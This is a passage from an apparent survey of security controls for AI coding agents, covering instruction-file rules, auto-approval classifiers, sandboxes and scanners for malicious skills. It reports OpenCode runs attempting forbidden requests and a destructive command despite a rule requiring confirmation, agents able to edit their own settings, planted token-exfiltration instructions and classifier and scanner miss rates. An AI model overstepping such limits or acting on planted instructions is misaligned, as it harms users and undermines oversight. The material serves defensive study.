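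### Rules that depend on the model

Many developers write their security rules in the instruction file. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how many of those rules Claude Code could enforce with its existing settings. A language model marked 870 of 4,661 candidate passages as security rules, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. Only 4.4% of the rules had a matching setting under the strictest standard of fit, and about 16% did under the loosest.

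For example, a setting can block the exact command in "Never run `npm publish`". No setting can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because Claude Code's settings match commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. A developer who writes both rules in CLAUDE.md gets no sign that enforcing the first takes a setting and enforcing the second takes extra software. Yan did not count hooks or generated checks such as Sharma's, so a team willing to add code could enforce more. Yan's search also found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files.

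Dhuri tested what a rules file does when an agent has the opportunity to break a security rule. This was a separate part of the experiment in which Codex lost a third of its score by following an unnecessary requirement. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each worked on small projects containing one of four temptations:

- a service that refused a request, next to a documented route marked "do not use"
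- an expired access token, next to a more powerful one and a destructive administrative command
- a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address
- a recommendation to install an unknown package for a job that Python's standard library could do

Gemini CLI was only in the main experiment because its prepaid credit ran out. Dhuri tested each agent with no file, with a rules file of about 300 words that included a rule against the temptation, and with a neutral file of similar length. All approval prompts were switched off. For the first three temptations, a small program called a *gate* sat between the agent and the service. It contained no language model, and it blocked and logged forbidden requests.

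The agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without a file and in 2 of 45 with the rules file. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. In one run, OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive command even though it had the AGENTS.md rule in its context that such a command needs a second person's confirmation. It then cited that rule in its final message.

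A mistake in Dhuri's script applied the gate to every run with no file or with the rules file, so the experiment does not measure how often those agents would have succeeded without it. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused three of them.

One result suggests that a written rule can change behavior. The powerful token that OpenCode found in the project reached the service in all five runs without a file, in four of five with the neutral file, and in none of five with the rules file. In one of those last five runs, OpenCode tried to use a token and the gate stopped it. The neutral file made little difference, so the rule itself probably had an effect, but five runs per setup are too few to be sure. A rules file may therefore reduce the number of attempts that a gate has to stop. Dhuri's gate could stop them only because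 the forbidden requests were known in advance.

Warnings in the system prompt also give only partial protection. The warning in NetInjectBench made two of three small models far safer but did not stop every attack. Dhuri cites *SkillShield*, in which security instructions in the system prompt reduced attacks but did not eliminate them. Dhuri also cites *IssueTrojanBench*, in which 66.5% of malicious requests passed every guardrail and nearly all the refusals came from the models rather than the harnesses.

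### Checking each tool call

The simplest check is to ask the user. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This is safe, but users cannot start a long task and walk away, so some turned the checks off. Anthropic advises against doing this outside an isolated environment.

Gemini CLI has settings between these extremes. A user can restrict the agent to reading, approve each action, automatically approve edits but not commands, or automatically approve everything. Approval also protects users only to the extent that they understand the request, which is difficult when a one-line command starts a skill's script.

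Claude Code's auto mode has a second model approve actions in the user's place. This classifier reads the conversation and blocks actions that go beyond the task, involve unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to result from hostile content, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode is the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider still have to turn it on.

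*Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's figures for real traffic, in which the classifier that automatically approves actions blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of the actions it should have blocked. The paper's independent test found that it let through a much larger share of such actions.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. False alarms alone could produce a similar figure. If a session has 25 harmless actions and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the chance of at least one block is

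$$1 - 0.996^{25} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The team would have to look at what the classifier blocked to know whether it had prevented any harm.

Codex has a similar reviewer, which judges actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. If the reviewer runs out of time or returns a malformed answer, the harness refuses the action.

A fixed rule is more predictable than a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code applies its deny rules, and rules that require asking the user, before it consults the classifier. Anthropic warns that a developer can add exceptions that override a company's softer restrictions, which the classifier interprets. A developer can't add such an exception to a deny rule in the company's managed settings.

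Codex's rules can include their own test cases. For example, a rule that allows `git status` can include a test that it does not match `git push`. Codex runs these tests when it loads the rule, so the developer gets immediate feedback, which Yan found missing from instruction files.

Other harnesses have different defaults. OpenCode permits almost everything inside the project but asks before touching folders outside it or reading `.env` files, which often contain passwords. If a user chooses "always allow" for a commit, the permission covers only `git commit`. Hermes blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole disk, even when the user has turned approvals off.

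### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox limits the files, network and programs that a command can reach, regardless of why the model issued it. Barbaste and colleagues compared the sandboxes of eleven harnesses in July 2026.

| Harness | Built-in sandbox |
|---|---|
| Codex | Yes, on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Yes, on the same three systems; also hides passwords and keys from commands |
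| Claude Code | Optional, with network limits |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Optional containers |
| Hermes | Only if the user runs commands in a container or on another machine |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |
| Pi | None, but users can add one as an extension |

Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox. They argue that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." That is reasonable, but it leaves users who never install an extension with no limit on what the agent does.

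Codex also protects its own settings. When it may write anywhere in a project, the project's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only, so a command in the sandbox cannot add a project skill or change the project's settings. Li and colleagues found that in most harnesses an agent with approvals turned off could edit its own configuration, which this rule prevents for the project's settings. The project's AGENTS.md is outside those folders, so a malicious dependency could still create one, as in NVIDIA's test. The rule also doesn't cover settings that apply to the whole computer, such as those Codex changed in the Downloads attack.

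Users can easily think a sandbox is stricter than it is. Yan notes that in Claude Code, a list of allowed websites blocks other sites only if the developer also turns on a strict setting or an administrator locks the list. Yan's own table of Claude Code's controls mistakenly described a setting that grants access to more folders as one that restricts access. Yan found the mistake in a later check, and it had not affected the results.

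A sandbox can stop a private file from reaching an outside server, as it did for OpenDevin in the README experiment, but it cannot prevent harm that stays within its limits. In NVIDIA's test, Codex had no internet access, but the attack still succeeded because the unwanted delay was in the code the user had asked Codex to edit.

### Scanners for skills

Marketplaces and companies can scan for malicious skills before an agent loads them. The fastest scanners search for patterns. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes one that processed 142 skills per second. It scores each skill on five measures, including dangerous commands, code that reads a password and then sends it out, and differences between what a skill declares and what its code does.

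They tested it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones they had made themselves. It caught 93% of the skills that sent data out, 5 of the 12 that worked mainly through written instructions, and none of the 11 that destroyed files. Legitimate cleanup scripts use the same deletion commands, so the text alone doesn't show whether a deletion is an attack.

Chen and colleagues then scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills and flagged 1.75% of them. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a company's own defences. Pattern scanners can also miss malicious skills. *Cloak and Detonate* found that repackaged ones usually evade static scanners, which inspect files without running them.

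Scanners that use a language model can consider whether a suspicious action fits the skill's purpose. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared nine scanners in 12 configurations. It tested them on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 ordinary ones, the most downloaded on ClawHub. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks, and most of the rest were artificial skills that had carried out their harm in a test run. The table shows six of the 12 configurations.

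| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Ordinary skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with a model | Rules and a model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | A model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

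The scanners that use a model caught far more attacks, but they also flagged ordinary skills that install programs or ask for access keys for good reasons. VirusTotal's near-perfect record on ordinary skills may be partly circular, because the researchers chose skills that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes a VirusTotal scan.

The choice of test set can reverse the ranking of scanners. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real attacks, because 86.6% of them delivered malware and VirusTotal recognises known malware very well. It caught only 9.1% of the real skills that stole passwords. Two accounts had published 81% of the real attacks, so a good score on them mostly reflects how well a scanner recognises attacks from those two accounts. On the full set, AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of the attacks that used malicious code but only 74.8% of those contained only in the written instructions.

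Guo and colleagues also tried 11 older security tools designed to find malicious software packages or planted prompts. Each either missed most of the malicious skills or flagged many of the ordinary ones. One tool for detecting planted prompts caught 99.7% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 ordinary skills.

### Small models as auditors

A company may not want to send its private skills to an outside service for checking. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, therefore used Gemma 4 E4B, an open-weight model small enough to run locally, and gave it only part of the work:

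1. Ordinary programs search the whole skill for sensitive actions and record the code around each one.
2. The model reads SKILL.md and works out what the skill is for and what access it should need.
3. A program combines the evidence with that description.
4. The model decides whether the actions make sense for the skill's purpose.

For example, sending data over the network would be normal for a skill that publishes a website but suspicious for one that formats documents. The table compares SkillLite with AI-Infra-Guard running on the same small model. Each cell gives the share of malicious skills caught, the share of ordinary skills wrongly flagged, and the time per skill.

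| Test set | SkillLite | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 86.9%, 5.1%, 27 s | 91.1%, 23.0%, 97 s |
| SkillTrustBench | 96.1%, 5.0%, 29 s | 90.2%, 23.7%, 84 s |
| The 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, with 299 ordinary ones | 73.7%, 4.8%, 19 s | 87.3%, 16.7%, 94 s |

SkillLite's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. On real attacks, it missed about a quarter of the malicious skills, while AI-Infra-Guard missed an eighth. One of SkillLite's developers also worked on MalSkillBench, and another belonged to the team that confirmed the 157 malicious skills, so the results on those two test sets are not fully independent.

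How SkillLite divided the work mattered more than the model it used. On SkillTrustBench, detection fell from 96.1% to 32.6% without the programs that collect evidence, and to 29.2% without the step that works out the skill's purpose. Ou and colleagues also tested five small models without this help, and SkillLite outperformed all of them on all three test sets. A small model is therefore a reasonable first reviewer for a team with private skills, if other software finds the evidence.

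### Running a skill to see what it does

A third kind of test runs the skill and records its actions. *Cloak and Detonate* describes SkillDetonate, in which an agent uses the skill inside an isolated container. When a program tries to read a sensitive file, such as a private login key, the system gives it a marker instead of the real contents. The system follows the marker from one program to another and through the model's context. It raises an alarm if the marked data goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill changes files outside the folders it may write to.

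SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the attacks in an artificial benchmark and 87.3% of attacks based on real malicious skills. The second figure excludes 81 of the 703 real skills because they would not run in the test setup. The false alarm rate was 2% (3 of 150 tests), but the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 6%. When the researchers turned off the tracking of marked data, the system still caught nearly as many attacks, but the false alarm rate rose to 16%, because ordinary skills also read sensitive files and use the network.

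Most of the misses happened because the test agent read the harmful instruction and didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. In others, the test lacked a necessary account or server, and a few ran out of time. A clean result therefore means that one agent did nothing harmful on one occasion. AIR's skill would have passed before the company changed the page that the skill linked to.

The test takes about 153 seconds per skill. At that speed, one machine would need 245 days to test the 138,133 skills that the SkillsMetric scanner processed in about 16 minutes. Chen and colleagues suggest having a pattern scanner check every skill, a model review the ones it flags, and a sandbox limit whatever gets through. This takes much less compute than having a model review every skill, but the model never reviews an attack that the scanner missed.

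### Detection or containment

Even a 2% false alarm rate is a heavy burden when malicious skills are rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of their collection as malicious. If a marketplace with that rate used SkillDetonate, the share of alarms that pointed to a malicious skill would be

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 0.873}{0.0016 \times 0.873 + 0.9984 \times 0.02} \approx 6.5\%,$$

or about 14 false alarms for every real one. On ClawHub in February, where 11.9% of the skills were malicious, about 85% of alarms would have been correct. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty, since they confirmed only 3.7% of the skills that their pattern search selected. Most of the skills that showed a warning sign when run but were not confirmed were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers.

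This is a strong argument for containment, or limiting what any skill can do whether or not someone has recognised it as malicious. A sandbox that blocks unknown addresses works equally well against a planted instruction, a malicious script and an honest mistake. If detection is the only defence, a single miss gives the attacker everything the agent can reach.

Containment can also block legitimate work. An agent without network access cannot install a library, read current documentation or open a pull request. In Dhuri's experiment, all 30 runs that met the refusing service behind the gate ended with the agent reporting the refusal, which was the right outcome for security but left the job unfinished. None of these studies measured how many ordinary tasks fail under a strict sandbox. The share probably differs a great deal between fixing a bug, which may need no network access, and researching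 a market, which may need hundreds of websites.

A team can set different limits for different jobs. To review a pull request in `shop`, the agent needs to read the code, run `compare_totals.py` and post a comment on GitHub. It doesn't need access to other websites or the password to the live invoice database. If the team allows only what the job needs, a poisoned skill could not send out invoices from the live database, because the agent would have no access to them. The skill could still make the agent write a misleading review or post private code in its comment, since the job requires permission to read the code and to post. A person therefore still has to read the review before anyone merges the change.
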